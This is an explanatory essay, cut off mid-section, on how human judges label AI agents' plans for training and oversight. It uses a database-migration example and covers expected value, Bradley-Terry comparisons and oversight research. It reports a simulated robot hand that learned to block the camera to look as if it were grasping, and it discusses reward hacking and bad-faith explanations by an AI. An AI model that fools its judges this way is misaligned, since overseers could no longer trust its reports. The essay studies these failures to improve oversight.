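# Human value estimates for an AI agent's candidate plans: what judges must supply for training and oversight

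## Plans, values and labels: the background

An AI agent is a program that works through a task by taking actions, such as running a command or editing a file, and using the result of each to choose the next. Most tasks can be done in more than one way, and an agent built on a language model can write out several plans before it starts. A plan is a proposed sequence of actions, or a description of one. A judge is a person who says how good they think a plan is by rating, ranking, approving or rejecting it, and the judge's recorded answer is a label. Designers, the people who build the agent and choose what to ask the judges, use labels to train agents and to decide whether a particular plan may go ahead.

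A label can be a number, a ranking or a simple "yes". An accurate number is hard for a judge to give, and a ranking is usually easier. Whether the easier label is good enough depends largely on how the designers use it.

### Reward and value

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score. The score for a single step is the reward, and the rule the agent uses to choose its actions is its policy. In current agents the policy is a large neural network, and training adjusts the network so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. A video game can supply the reward because it already keeps score. Designers use human labels because most office work has no such score.

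Value is reward with the future counted in. The value of a situation is the total reward that the agent can expect from there onwards, provided it keeps to its policy:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \mid s_0 = s\,\right]$$

Here *s* is the situation, π is the policy, and the *r* terms are the rewards now, one step later, two steps later and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. When it is below 1, later rewards count for less, and when it is 1, all rewards count equally. The symbol 𝔼 means expectation, which is the average over all possible courses of events, weighted by their probability.

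A step can earn a positive reward and still lower the value of the agent's position. Suppose an agent has copied a set of files to a new machine and now deletes the originals. A scoring rule that rewards freeing storage would give this step a positive reward. But if nobody has checked the copies, the step also lowers the value of the agent's position, because a corrupt file no longer has a backup.

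When a plan can end in one of a few outcomes, each outcome can be given a utility, which is a number for how good it is on a scale where differences have meaning. The plan's expected value is the sum of each outcome's probability times its utility. A human value estimate is a person's guess at a quantity like this. The utilities have to reflect what somebody cares about, but the term otherwise has little to do with "human values" in the moral sense.

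Training an agent takes far more scores than people have time to give. Designers therefore train a second model, called a reward model, on the labels they have so that it can predict how judges would score something new. If judges consistently overrate a certain kind of plan, a reward model that predicts their scores perfectly will overrate it too.

### Two plans for one database

Take a company that asks an agent to move its customer database to a new server. The agent comes back with two plans:

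- Plan A follows a familiar route. It has a 95% chance of success, worth +10, and a 5% chance of a delay, worth −2.
- Plan B follows an inventive route. It has a 98% chance of success, worth +14, and a 2% chance of data loss, worth −100.

The worths are utilities, and all the numbers here are true by stipulation. A real judge would see only two prose descriptions of the plans, perhaps with the agent's own assurances. She would have to find out or guess that Plan B can lose data, how often it would, and how bad the loss would be.

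Judging a plan differs from judging a finished answer because the plan's consequences have not happened yet. The judge has to rate a range of possible outcomes, some of them rare, that depend on details the description may leave out, such as the state of the old server or what the agent will do when a command fails halfway through. If the company had asked the agent to summarise a contract instead, she could check the summary against the contract. She might lack the patience or legal training, and she might get it wrong, but the check would not depend on future events.

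A judge can also read two finished summaries side by side, whereas the company will carry out at most one of its two plans and will never learn how the other would have gone. Judging the chosen plan afterwards removes some of the guesswork, but by then the company has already carried it out.

### Training and oversight

In training, a label changes what the agent tends to propose. Designers collect hundreds or thousands of labels, fit a reward model to them, and adjust the policy towards plans that score well. Each label has a small effect, spread over many later plans, most of them for other tasks. Judges' random errors tend to average out, but the reward model learns any habit the judges share. If judges as a group overlook rare losses, the agent will learn to propose plans with rare losses, whether or not the gain justifies the risk.

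In oversight, a label decides whether a particular plan runs, so errors don't average out across plans. If the judge approves Plan B without noticing that it can lose data, and the 2% case happens, the customer records are lost even if all her other verdicts that month were sound.

Training and oversight may therefore need different information. For training, it can be enough to know that one plan is better than another, even if neither should run, because designers then know which kind of proposal to encourage. A judge who has to approve or reject Plan A needs to compare it with not running it. Knowing that A is better than B doesn't settle that, since leaving the database where it is, or asking the agent for a third plan, might be better than both. Oversight can also need less information than training. A company with a firm rule against risking its records can reject Plan B as soon as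 someone sees that it might lose them, without estimating how valuable a success would be. That label would be enough for the company, but a reward model would learn little from it about how good Plan B is.

### From considered ratings to comparisons of clips

In 2014 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed an agent guided entirely by a person's judgment of its actions. Before each step, the agent estimates how a particular person would rate every available action if he considered it at length, and it takes the action with the highest expected rating. In the simplest version, the agent predicts the rating from 0 to 1 that the person would give after a few hours' thought. Christiano called this behaviour approval-directed, in contrast with that of an agent that pursues a goal by whatever means it finds.

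Christiano expected mistakes in the set-up to do less damage this way. If the person rates carelessly, the agent should merely work half-heartedly, whereas a badly specified goal could produce an agent that works against its users and hides the fact. The approach also limits performance. An approval-directed chess player makes the moves that the person thinks are good, which may not be good moves, and Christiano accepted that the agent's decisions would be limited by whichever was weaker, the person or the agent. He also granted that such an agent might find actions that the person rates highly only because the person misunderstands them.

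One of his examples has the same structure as Plan B. An agent is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. It puts the chance of a collapse at 1% and believes that the person knows for certain whether the bridge will hold. Suppose the person always gives the best action a 1 and every other action a 0. Crossing is then very probably the action that gets the 1, so the agent crosses. The ratings always correctly identify the best action, but they don't show how bad a collapse would be, so the agent can't weigh the small chance of disaster against the convenience of crossing.

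Christiano left the prediction of ratings mostly to future machine learning, though one option he sketched was to learn them from labelled examples. Three years later he was among the researchers who built something in that spirit. Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), trained agents to play Atari games and to control simulated robots without any access to the true score. Three processes ran side by side:

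1. The agent acted in its environment, and a standard learning algorithm adjusted its policy to maximise the reward that a reward model predicted.
2. The system picked pairs of short clips from the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and showed them to a person, who said which clip was better, that they were equally good, or that she could not compare them.
3. A further step of training fitted the reward model to all the comparisons so far.

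They asked for comparisons because people gave these more consistently than scores. To turn comparisons into rewards, the method treats the reward as a hidden quantity that explains the choices. Write R₁ and R₂ for the total reward that the model assigns to the two clips. The predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

Equal totals give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points about 95%. Training adjusts the rewards so that these probabilities fit the recorded answers as closely as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that one answer in ten was random, since people make some errors however large the difference between the clips.

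Only the gap between R₁ and R₂ matters in this formula. Adding 50 to both totals leaves every prediction the same, so the comparisons cannot fix where zero lies, and the researchers rescaled the rewards to average zero. An arbitrary zero does no harm in training, where the agent only has to learn which behaviour is better, but it matters a good deal for oversight. A reward model trained on comparisons between plans can rank A above B without showing whether either is better than leaving the database alone, unless the judges also compared the plans with that option.

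The method needed very little human time, because people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. On the simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons brought the agents close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. The Atari results, with 5,500 comparisons per game, were more uneven. In Qbert the agent never got past the first level, and Christiano and colleagues suspected that short clips of that game were too confusing to judge. In the racing game Enduro, however, the agent trained on human labels did better than a standard algorithm with access to the game's score. Agents that learn from the score struggle in Enduro because they seldom overtake another car by accident, whereas the human judges gave credit for any progress towards overtaking. The judges were crediting behaviour for what it was likely to lead to,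 so their labels already contained some value as well as reward.

*Learning from human preferences* (2017), the OpenAI post that accompanied the research, describes the best-known failure from this work. A simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The judges believed what they saw, so the training rewarded this behaviour. The researchers addressed this case by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. OpenAI concluded more generally that the method performs only as well as the evaluator's intuition about what correct behaviour looks like.

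The conditions were favourable. Contractors compared behaviour that had already taken place, all of it in simulation, where a fall or a crash did no harm, and the average comparison took them three to five seconds.

Designers now give agents much longer tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by the time a human expert would need to complete it (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). Its newest measurement is in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), that measurement shows recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finishing tasks of about a working week. Companies' data on their own everyday work give far smaller figures. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds 80% success only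 on tasks of around nine minutes at Google and, after his own adjustment, sixteen minutes at OpenAI. Even nine minutes is much longer than a two-second clip, and at the upper end a judge has to assess a week's work from a description, before anyone has done it.

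## What an accurate expected-value label would require

A perfectly accurate label for a plan would be its expected value:

$$V(\text{plan}) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid \text{plan}) \times U(o)$$

Here *o* stands for an outcome, P(*o* | plan) for its probability under the plan, and U(*o*) for its utility. The arithmetic is easy, but a judge first has to supply:

- a list of outcomes that covers everything that could happen, without overlaps
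- a probability for each outcome, adding up to 100%
- a utility for each outcome, all on one scale, so that she can weigh a lost afternoon against a lost customer file
- a time horizon, after which she stops counting consequences
- an assumption about how the agent will act after its first step

For the two database plans, the stipulated numbers give

$$V(A) = 0.95 \times 10 + 0.05 \times (-2) = 9.4$$

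$$V(B) = 0.98 \times 14 + 0.02 \times (-100) = 11.72$$

Plan B's expected value is 2.32 higher than Plan A's, even with the possible data loss included. That result depends on valuing the loss at −100. A company that valued it at −250 would get 8.72 for Plan B and should choose Plan A.

### A missing outcome

Suppose Plan B has a third outcome that the judge never thought of. The move finishes and every check passes, but a setting on the new server leaves the customer records open to anyone on the internet. This is worth −200. Such cases look like successes, so their probability *p* comes out of the 98%. Each one replaces +14 with −200, a difference of 214:

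$$V(B) = 11.72 - 214p$$

At a probability of 3%, Plan B falls to 5.3, far below Plan A. Plan B drops below Plan A once the probability exceeds 2.32 ÷ 214, or about 1.1%. A judge who got every other number right but missed something that happens about once in ninety runs would still prefer the wrong plan.

Her probabilities added up to 100% without the exposed records, so she could not have noticed the omission from her own figures. She could set aside 1% for "something else", but she would then need a utility for it. Choosing −200 instead of −5 would lower Plan B's expected value by almost 2 points, which is most of its lead.

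The probability at which the plans' ranking reverses is the gap between their values divided by the difference in value between a success and the missed outcome. The table shows this probability for the actual gap and for a smaller one, with a success worth +14 in both cases.

| Worth of the missed outcome | Flips at (gap of 2.32) | Flips at (gap of 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 6.8% | 1.5% |
| −200 | 1.1% | 0.23% |
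| −2,000 | 0.12% | 0.025% |

When two plans are close and the worst loss is large, the judge needs probabilities accurate to a fraction of a percentage point. Experience alone will rarely provide them, however well she forecasts. If Plan B exposed the records in 1.1% of runs, someone who had watched 100 such moves would have about a one in three chance of having seen no exposure. She would need about 275 runs without an exposure to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1.1%. Her estimate for the data loss she already knows about can be less precise, because its probability could double from 2% to 4% before the two plans had equal expected value.

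Training can tolerate some kinds of error better than others. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained an agent in a small grid world to push a block into a hole, using estimates of each step's future usefulness as part of the reward. They added random noise to correct estimates. The agent did the task more consistently with better estimates, but even with a lot of noise the researchers could find a setting at which it performed well. That noise had no consistent direction, whereas a judge who overlooks the exposure of records will always err in favour of plans that risk it.

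### How far ahead to count

Suppose now that there is no hidden exposure, but every successful run of Plan B leaves an unusual configuration whose cleanup next year counts as a loss of 3 points. A judge who looks one month ahead still gets 11.72 for Plan B, but one who looks two years ahead subtracts 0.98 × 3 and gets 8.78, which ranks Plan A first. If she weights next year's loss at 70%, Plan B comes to 9.66 and ranks first again.

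These judges agree on all the facts about the plan but differ on the horizon and the discount, so designers who want comparable numbers have to tell them which to use. Without instructions, judges may well use too short a horizon. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, lists myopia among the documented biases that could affect people who rate AI outputs.

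Designers can also reduce how much the overseer has to forecast. Farquhar and colleagues describe a variant of their method that adds up the rewards the agent actually receives over a set number of steps and uses the overseer's estimate only for what comes after. They warn that using more steps generally gives the agent more scope for reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers would not want if they understood it. At the shortest setting, the agent optimises one step at a time, and the overseer's estimate has to cover everything after that step.

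### Measuring utilities with gambles

Decision theory has a standard way to find numbers like the −100 for data loss. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if a person's choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions, one can assign utilities to the outcomes so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Two of the utilities can be chosen freely, like the numbers for the freezing and boiling points on a thermometer, and her choices determine the rest.

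Take the company's IT manager, and fix a success by the inventive route at +14 and data loss at −100. Now offer her a choice. She can have a success by the familiar route for certain, or she can take a gamble that gives the inventive success with probability *p* and data loss otherwise. At *p* = 90% she takes the certain success, and at 99% she takes the gamble. The questioner narrows the range until she can't choose between them, say at 96.5%. The two options must then have equal utility:

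$$U(\text{familiar success}) = 0.965 \times 14 + 0.035 \times (-100) \approx 10$$

If she is indifferent between a certain delay and the gamble at 86%, the same calculation gives the delay a value of about −2. Exposed records are worse than data loss, so the questioner has to make data loss the certain option and ask whether she would take it or a gamble between the inventive success and exposed records. If she is indifferent when the chance of success is 46.7%, exposed records have a value of −200.

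As the judge first understood it, Plan B is one of these gambles, with a 98% chance of the inventive success. According to the manager's answers, Plan A is as good as the same gamble with about a 96% chance of that success, so she should prefer Plan B.

The weak point is the precision of her answers. If she had answered 99% instead of 96.5% for the familiar success, its utility would have been 12.86 and Plan A's expected value about 12.1, higher than Plan B's. Few managers have a firm view about the difference between a 1% and a 3.5% chance of losing the customer records.

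People also break the consistency conditions systematically. Suppose the questioner halves all the probabilities, so that both options carry a 50% chance that nothing happens and the old server stays. Under the theory, the manager's preference should not change. But many people who prefer a guaranteed gain to a gamble switch to the gamble once neither option is guaranteed, a pattern the economist Maurice Allais described in the 1950s. If certainty itself attracts the manager, questions about guaranteed successes will make the familiar route look better than other questions would. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* also lists risk aversion among raters' biases, and suggests that designers could learn a model of such biases and correct for them.

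Even if the manager's answers were consistent, they would reflect only the manager's preferences. The customers whose records are at stake might answer differently, and the method cannot put two people's utilities on a common scale. It is also slow, since each new kind of outcome needs its own series of questions.

### What the agent does after the first step

A step can be excellent for an agent that knows how to continue and terrible for one that doesn't. Reinforcement learning has separate symbols for the two cases:

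$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma V^{\pi}(s_1)\right] \qquad Q^{*}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma V^{*}(s_1)\right]$$

Q^π and Q* both give the value of taking action *a* in situation *s*, which leads to a new situation *s*₁. Q^π assumes that the agent then follows its present policy π, including its mistakes, while Q* assumes that the agent acts optimally from *s*₁ on.

Suppose the agent can start by moving the database while customers are using it, or by shutting it down and copying it overnight. The live move is more valuable if it succeeds, but it needs careful handling, and a mistake loses data. Even when an expert makes no mistakes, the live move will fail through bad luck 1% of the time.

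| First step | Finished by an expert (Q*) | Finished by a clumsy agent (Q^π) |
|---|---|---|
| Live move (+14 or −100) | 99% success: 12.86 | 80% success: −8.8 |
| Overnight copy (+10 or −2) | 99% success: 9.88 | 90% success: 8.8 |

A judge who labels the live move by Q* gives it the higher score and encourages the clumsy agent to start a procedure it can't finish. The right label also changes as the agent improves. Once it completes either procedure 97% of the time, the live move is worth 10.58 and the overnight copy 9.64, so the label that was correct for the clumsy agent is now wrong.

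*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) describes an experiment that ran into this problem with simulated judges. Agents learned to collect apples in a 3D environment using approval scores from a network that had learned the task from the true rewards. Those scores approximated Q*. The researchers noted that the scores should ideally follow Q^π, but this would require continually adjusting them to the agent's current policy, which people might find unnatural when giving feedback. The best approval-trained agent still averaged 13.7 points, against 14.8 for an agent with access to the true rewards. But these averages come from the end of training, when the agent played well and the difference between Q^π and Q* was probably small. The difference could matter much more early in training, or on a task where a single mistake can cause failure.

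A third assumption, which human judges may make without noticing, is that the agent will continue as they would. Farquhar and colleagues discuss making this assumption deliberately. If the overseer predicts how she would finish the task herself and approves only of steps that would help her, the agent learns only what she could use. They consider this one of the safest options and also the most restrictive, because she has to be able to complete the whole plan. They expect that it will often be better for her to assume the agent carries on and predict how useful the step will be, without watching what the agent does next. In the database case, an expert who imagines finishing the job herself will approve the live move, so her approval is safe only if the agent is about as careful as she is.

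A written plan may not give the judge enough information to make that prediction. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error, such as a wrong value in one command. For example, the plan "Copy the records to the new server" reads the same whether or not the agent will later type the wrong server's name.

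### Knowing what the agent knows

No judge knows the true probabilities, so an exact label seems unattainable. About a year after proposing approval-directed agents, Christiano argued that a judge can guide an agent without knowing these probabilities and only needs to know everything the agent knows.

His example has two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. With enough thought, people could work out which one. But for the agent to choose well, the judge only has to work out which box is more likely to hold the diamond, given the agent's evidence and at least as much thinking time as the agent has. A label that reflects a fact the agent doesn't have can't improve its choice, because the agent can't act on that fact.

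Some numbers help to test this. Say the agent has heard a rattle in box B and puts the chance that the diamond is there at 90%. A judge who has heard the rattle too will give B the higher label. A judge who has looked inside will give full marks to the right box, but the agent doesn't know what she saw. It expects B to get full marks with a probability of 90%, so it still chooses B. In symbols, with K for what the agent knows and J for what the judge knows,

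$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid J]\;\big|\;K\,\big] = \mathbb{E}[U \mid K] \quad \text{whenever } J \text{ includes } K$$

When a judge knows more than the agent, the agent's best prediction of the judge's estimate of an option's utility is also the agent's own best estimate of that utility. This holds only if the judge labels each option with how good it is. The judge in Christiano's bridge example knew more than the agent, but her ratings still misled it because they showed only which action was best.

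Now suppose the agent has heard the rattle but the judge hasn't, and for some weak reason she puts the chance that the diamond is in box A at 60%. An agent that has learned to predict her labels will choose A and find the diamond one time in ten, although it could have used the rattle to find it nine times in ten. Training on many such labels would teach it to ignore rattles.

Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, requires the judge's score to be an efficient estimate of the true utility relative to the agent, which means that the agent cannot predict in which direction the score will be wrong. According to the entry, this is difficult even for a judge who is smarter than the agent. For example, an agent that read the old server's error logs while drafting its plans knows about a failing disk, but a smarter judge who sees only two paragraphs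 does not. One remedy, in the LessWrong version of *informed oversight*, is to show the judge the agent's thought processes as well, but she would then have to understand something about how the agent thinks.

An agent's extra knowledge can go unused even when the agent deceives no one. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) models an AI that can privately know its next action is harmful and can ask a human for oversight. The best joint strategy doesn't depend on how likely harm seemed beforehand, because the human can infer the danger from the request. But a human who relies only on her prior belief, and thinks harm unlikely, would decline to oversee, so the AI doesn't ask and the harm occurs even though a shutdown would have prevented it.

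When the judge and the agent are equally ignorant, as they might be about the exposed records, the judge fully meets Christiano's condition. This is the best possible result for training, since the agent could not have chosen better with what it knew. But it does little for oversight, because the company's records are still on the internet.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* draws the same boundary. If overseers know everything the AI "knew" when it produced an output, and always endorse outputs correctly, they can rule out misalignment, which the paper defines as an AI knowingly causing harm that its developers did not intend. They could still miss harm that neither they nor the AI foresaw. The paper's example is a new chemical compound with unexpectedly destructive properties. It classes such cases as mistakes and recommends other protections, such as an independent safety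 check on each action or a gradual move to higher-stakes work. It also considers severe harm from a mistake alone relatively implausible, but "severe" here means harm on a much larger scale than damage to one company's database.

The condition is also harder to meet than the diamond example suggests. The paper counts everything contained in the system as knowledge, including habits from training that the AI could not describe. A judge can hear a rattle by listening to the box, but she has no comparable way to learn a statistical pattern that a network picked up from millions of documents.

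### Judging a plan by its reasons

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, holds that a judge can evaluate a plan correctly without predicting each of its consequences. If she can see that the agent made the plan in the normal way, to achieve what people want, she may be justified in expecting good consequences without knowing what they will be. He made the point in a debate over the researcher Alex Turner's objections to agents that look for highly rated plans. Companies do something similar when they approve a trusted engineer's proposal without following every step.

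The best example for this view comes from the board game Go. In 2016, in its second game against the grandmaster Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo made a move, now known as Move 37, that looked like a blunder to top players. After the game they understood that it was brilliant. As Farquhar and colleagues observe, no human overseer could have predicted how advantageous the move was, so an honest judge would have given it a low label. Someone reasoning in Shah's way might have allowed it because the program chose its moves to win and was very good at winning.

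But Go has an exact rule for who has won. Farquhar and colleagues warn that when designers may have specified the reward badly, people can't reliably tell whether an incomprehensible strategy is a good one that people never discovered or a bad one that the reward wrongly favours. The judge would have to find out why the agent chose it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who work with agents, says that users need to review how an agent worked as well as what it produced, because reward hacking can lead it to produce the right output for the wrong reasons.

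Asking the agent for its reasons may not be enough. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that an AI can give a convincing explanation in bad faith, and that some sound reasons can't be put briefly into words. Shah's leading candidate is interpretability, the field that tries to work out what a model is doing from its internal computations. A judge with good enough tools could check whether the agent chose Plan B because it would serve the company or because its description would appeal to her.

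Suppose she checks, and the agent's reasons are good. It wanted to move the records quickly and safely, and it estimated the chance of data loss at 2%. She no longer has to worry about its motives, but she still needs reason to believe that 2% is about right and that the agent weighs a data loss as heavily as the company would. If the agent also overlooked the exposed records, she won't find them by examining its motives or reasoning. And if it proposed Plan A for equally good reasons, she still has to compare the two plans or leave the choice to the agent.

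## When a ranking of plans is enough

To choose between Plan A and Plan B, a judge only needs to know which plan is better, not the figures 9.4 and 11.72. Her label is an ordinal judgment if it gives only the ranking, and a cardinal judgment if it also gives the size of the difference.

### Ranking whole plans

Suppose the agent writes five plans for moving the database, and the judge ranks them correctly, taking all their risks into account. The company can then carry out the top plan knowing it is the best of the five. This holds whether the second-best plan was almost as good or would have ruined the company.

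A judge doesn't have to compare every pair of plans. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) gives an example with four items. If a judge prefers A to B and C to D, and then prefers B to C, her answers suggest that A is better than D, although she never compared those two directly.

The difficulty is judging the plans correctly. A judge who never thinks of the exposed records will put Plan B first whether she gives scores or a ranking.

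### Ranking outcomes

A ranking of outcomes doesn't determine a ranking of the plans that lead to them. Designers therefore can't rank the plans just by having her rank the possible outcomes and leaving the agent, which may know more about how servers fail, to estimate how likely each one is.

Suppose a judge ranks three outcomes, where the worst has a utility of 0 and the best has a utility of 1. One plan leads to the middle outcome for certain. Another leads to the best or the worst with equal probability, so its expected utility is 0.5. The gamble is the better plan if the middle outcome has a utility of 0.2, and the certain plan is better if it has a utility of 0.8. The judge's ranking of the outcomes is the same in both cases, so it doesn't determine which plan is better.

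In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) use a similar choice between a risky action and a safe one to argue that reward models need to learn the strength of preferences as well as their order. In the database plans, data loss is the worst outcome whether it is worth −100 or −250, but which plan is better depends on which of those values it has.

The IT manager's choices between gambles were also ordinal, but they determined her utilities because the questioner had stated the odds. Comparisons between risky plans can therefore show how bad a data loss is, provided the designers know what odds the judge had in mind. They usually don't know this when the plans are described in prose. If she ranks Plan B last, they can't tell whether she thinks losing data is very bad or has overestimated the chance of it.

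### One policy for many tasks

The policy being trained is a single network that has to handle every task, so an adjustment that improves its plans for one task can make its plans for another worse. Designers then need to know whether the gain outweighs the loss, and they can't learn this from separate rankings of each task's plans, even if the judges rank them perfectly.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, proved that no training method that uses only comparisons within each task can find the most preferred model in every case. They wrote about chatbots, so their tasks are prompts, the requests that users type, and their judges compare two replies to the same prompt.

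The proof needs only two models and two prompts. Model 1 gives the better reply to the first prompt, and Model 2 to the second. Two developers agree on which reply is better for each prompt, but one cares more about the first prompt and so prefers Model 1 overall, while the other cares more about the second and prefers Model 2. If both developers label pairs of replies, they produce identical data, however many labels they give. A training method that uses only this data has to return the same model to both, so one of them gets the wrong model.

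This argument holds even if the judges are careful and labels are plentiful. The developers don't have to disagree in practice, since the second developer only represents another set of priorities that the first could have had. The data don't show which set the first developer has.

Whitfill and Slocum illustrate the theorem by comparing two models on three prompts. Model A corrects a critical medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100. Model B does better by 0.2 on each of the other two. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, but Model A is better overall by 99.6.

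The same can happen with plans. Say that training could produce either a cautious agent or a polished one. The cautious agent writes a better plan for the database, by 100, because it avoids a data loss. The polished agent writes tidier plans for a sales report and a meeting schedule, each better by 0.2. Judges who compare the two agents' plans task by task will record two wins for the polished agent and one for the cautious agent.

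The theorem does not show how often this happens. If one policy produces the best plan on every task, comparisons are enough to identify it. Whitfill and Slocum looked for conflicts by tracking 100 examples in a training run that used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The model's fit to the judges' choices improved on average, but on 27% of the examples the fit was worse at the end than at the start. In that run, at least, training regularly traded a worse fit on some examples for a better fit on others, and the comparisons contained no information about which examples to prioritise.

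Judges don't have to supply exact utilities to close this gap. Whitfill and Slocum also worked out which changes of scale leave the best policy unchanged. Two sets of scores rank all policies identically if, and only if,

$$r_1(x,y) = a\,r_2(x,y) + b(x), \qquad a > 0$$

Here *x* is the task and *y* is the plan. The multiplier *a* has to be the same for every task, but the constant *b* can differ between tasks. Adding 50 to the score of every plan for the database task doesn't change which policy is best, because the agent gets the extra 50 whichever plan it proposes. Neither does doubling every score on every task. But doubling only the database scores makes that task count twice as much relative to the others, which can change which policy is best. So for training, the judges' labels have to measure differences between plans on the same scale across tasks, but they don't have to establish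 a zero point.

### Inferring strength from choices

Reward models trained on comparisons do produce numbers, and designers use them as if they measured strength. The numbers come from the formula that Christiano and colleagues used to turn choices between clips into rewards. It is known as the Bradley-Terry model, after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. Solved for the difference in reward, it reads

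$$R_1 - R_2 = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where *p* is the share of choices that go to the first option. A share of 73% again means a lead of 1, and a share of 99% means a lead of 4.6.

The model assumes that people choose less consistently when two options are close in value, and that the share of choices follows this exact curve. That is plausible when judges hesitate because the options are about equally good. But a small difference can also be obvious. Whitfill and Slocum compare fixing an obvious spelling mistake with correcting dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone will choose the corrected version in both cases. If the share is 99% in each, the model gives both improvements the same value, 4.6.

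With plans, the error can also go the other way. Suppose 99% of judges prefer a plan without a spelling mistake, but only 60% notice that a plan would expose the customer records and reject it for that reason. The formula gives 4.6 for the spelling and 0.4 for the records. The reward model therefore learns to give the spelling about eleven times as much weight, because the share of choices here measures how easily judges can see a difference.

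Most datasets don't show how often judges choose one reply over another. Whitfill and Slocum point out that these datasets typically hold one comparison per pair of replies, so the reward model has to estimate this share from similar pairs. Repeating each comparison would help if the formula were right. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) note that many comparisons of each pair, all made with the same utilities, would be enough to recover those utilities up to a constant.

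But the result depends on the curve that relates utilities to choice probabilities. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, consider a variant in which the chance of choosing an option is proportional to its utility. A judge then chooses the better option 75% of the time whether the utilities are 0.9 and 0.3 or 0.09 and 0.03. Designers can estimate the ratio of the utilities from her choices, but no amount of data will show them whether the task matters much. They would also have to know beforehand which curve their judges follow, the paper's authors add. If a judge always chooses the better option, her choices don't show how much better it is.

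### How large the loss can be

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi criticised the Bradley-Terry assumption and also asked how much worse a policy can get when training relies on comparisons. They assume perfect judges and unlimited data, and they treat training as choosing which existing strategy a model applies to each request. The following numbers fit one of their examples, with a database agent's habits in place of their abstract strategies.

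| Habit | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight ahead | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Back up first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| Rebuild from scratch | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The agent can't tell in advance which kind of task it has, so it must adopt one habit for all three. Backing up first is never the best choice on any task, but it has the highest total across the three. Going straight ahead wins four of its six comparisons, backing up wins three and rebuilding wins two. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an agent on a reward model fitted to people's comparisons. In this idealised setting, it selects the habit with the most wins, so the agent learns to go straight ahead.

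A cleverer method couldn't reliably do better with the same data. If backing up were worth only 0.1 on the third task, every comparison would have the same result, but the total for backing up would fall to 1.9 and going straight ahead would be the right choice.

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi suspect that comparisons particularly penalize careful habits. To test this, they took 50 maths and reasoning questions and selected two correct answers to each, one of which went back to recheck or redo earlier steps. Gemini 2.0 Pro, a Google model standing in for a human judge, preferred the more direct answer in a substantial majority of cases. That preference is reasonable for these questions, where going back only made the answer longer, but on other questions going back catches mistakes. A judge who compares finished jobs could discourage backups in the same way, because a backup looks like wasted time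 when nothing goes wrong.

They also proved that, for any model and any training method based on comparisons, there are utilities for which the best available policy beats the trained one by a factor that grows at least with the square root of the number of strategies. Researchers who study voting call this factor distortion. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't predict the loss on an ordinary set of tasks. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, citing earlier work on voting, report that the number of cardinal labels, or numerical answers, needed to keep the factor below a fixed limit grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. Judges could use these labels to flag especially poor results or to indicate how strong a particular preference is.

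Disagreement among judges adds a further loss. Gölz and colleagues assume that each user chooses by the Bradley-Terry model, but with their own utilities between 0 and 1. Stronger preferences then affect the data more, but less than proportionally. Suppose that five users find option X better by 0.1 and a sixth finds option Y better by 1, so Y has the higher average utility. If the model multiplies differences in utility by 5, each of the five chooses X about 62% of the time and the sixth chooses Y about 99% of the time. X still wins 52% of all comparisons, because the sixth user's preference is ten times as strong as each of the others but moves the result only four times as much.

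At that setting, the bound implies that a method with one comparison per user gets at most about 40% of the achievable average utility in the worst case. RLHF can do much worse, especially when training keeps the new policy close to the original model, as it usually does. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative, looks for a policy that no other policy would beat in direct comparisons, and it achieves the best possible worst-case guarantee.

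Researchers disagree about whether such cases are common. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) lists a reply titled *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited: RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner*. A company whose judges all apply the same priorities can largely avoid the losses from disagreement, but it still faces trade-offs between tasks.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

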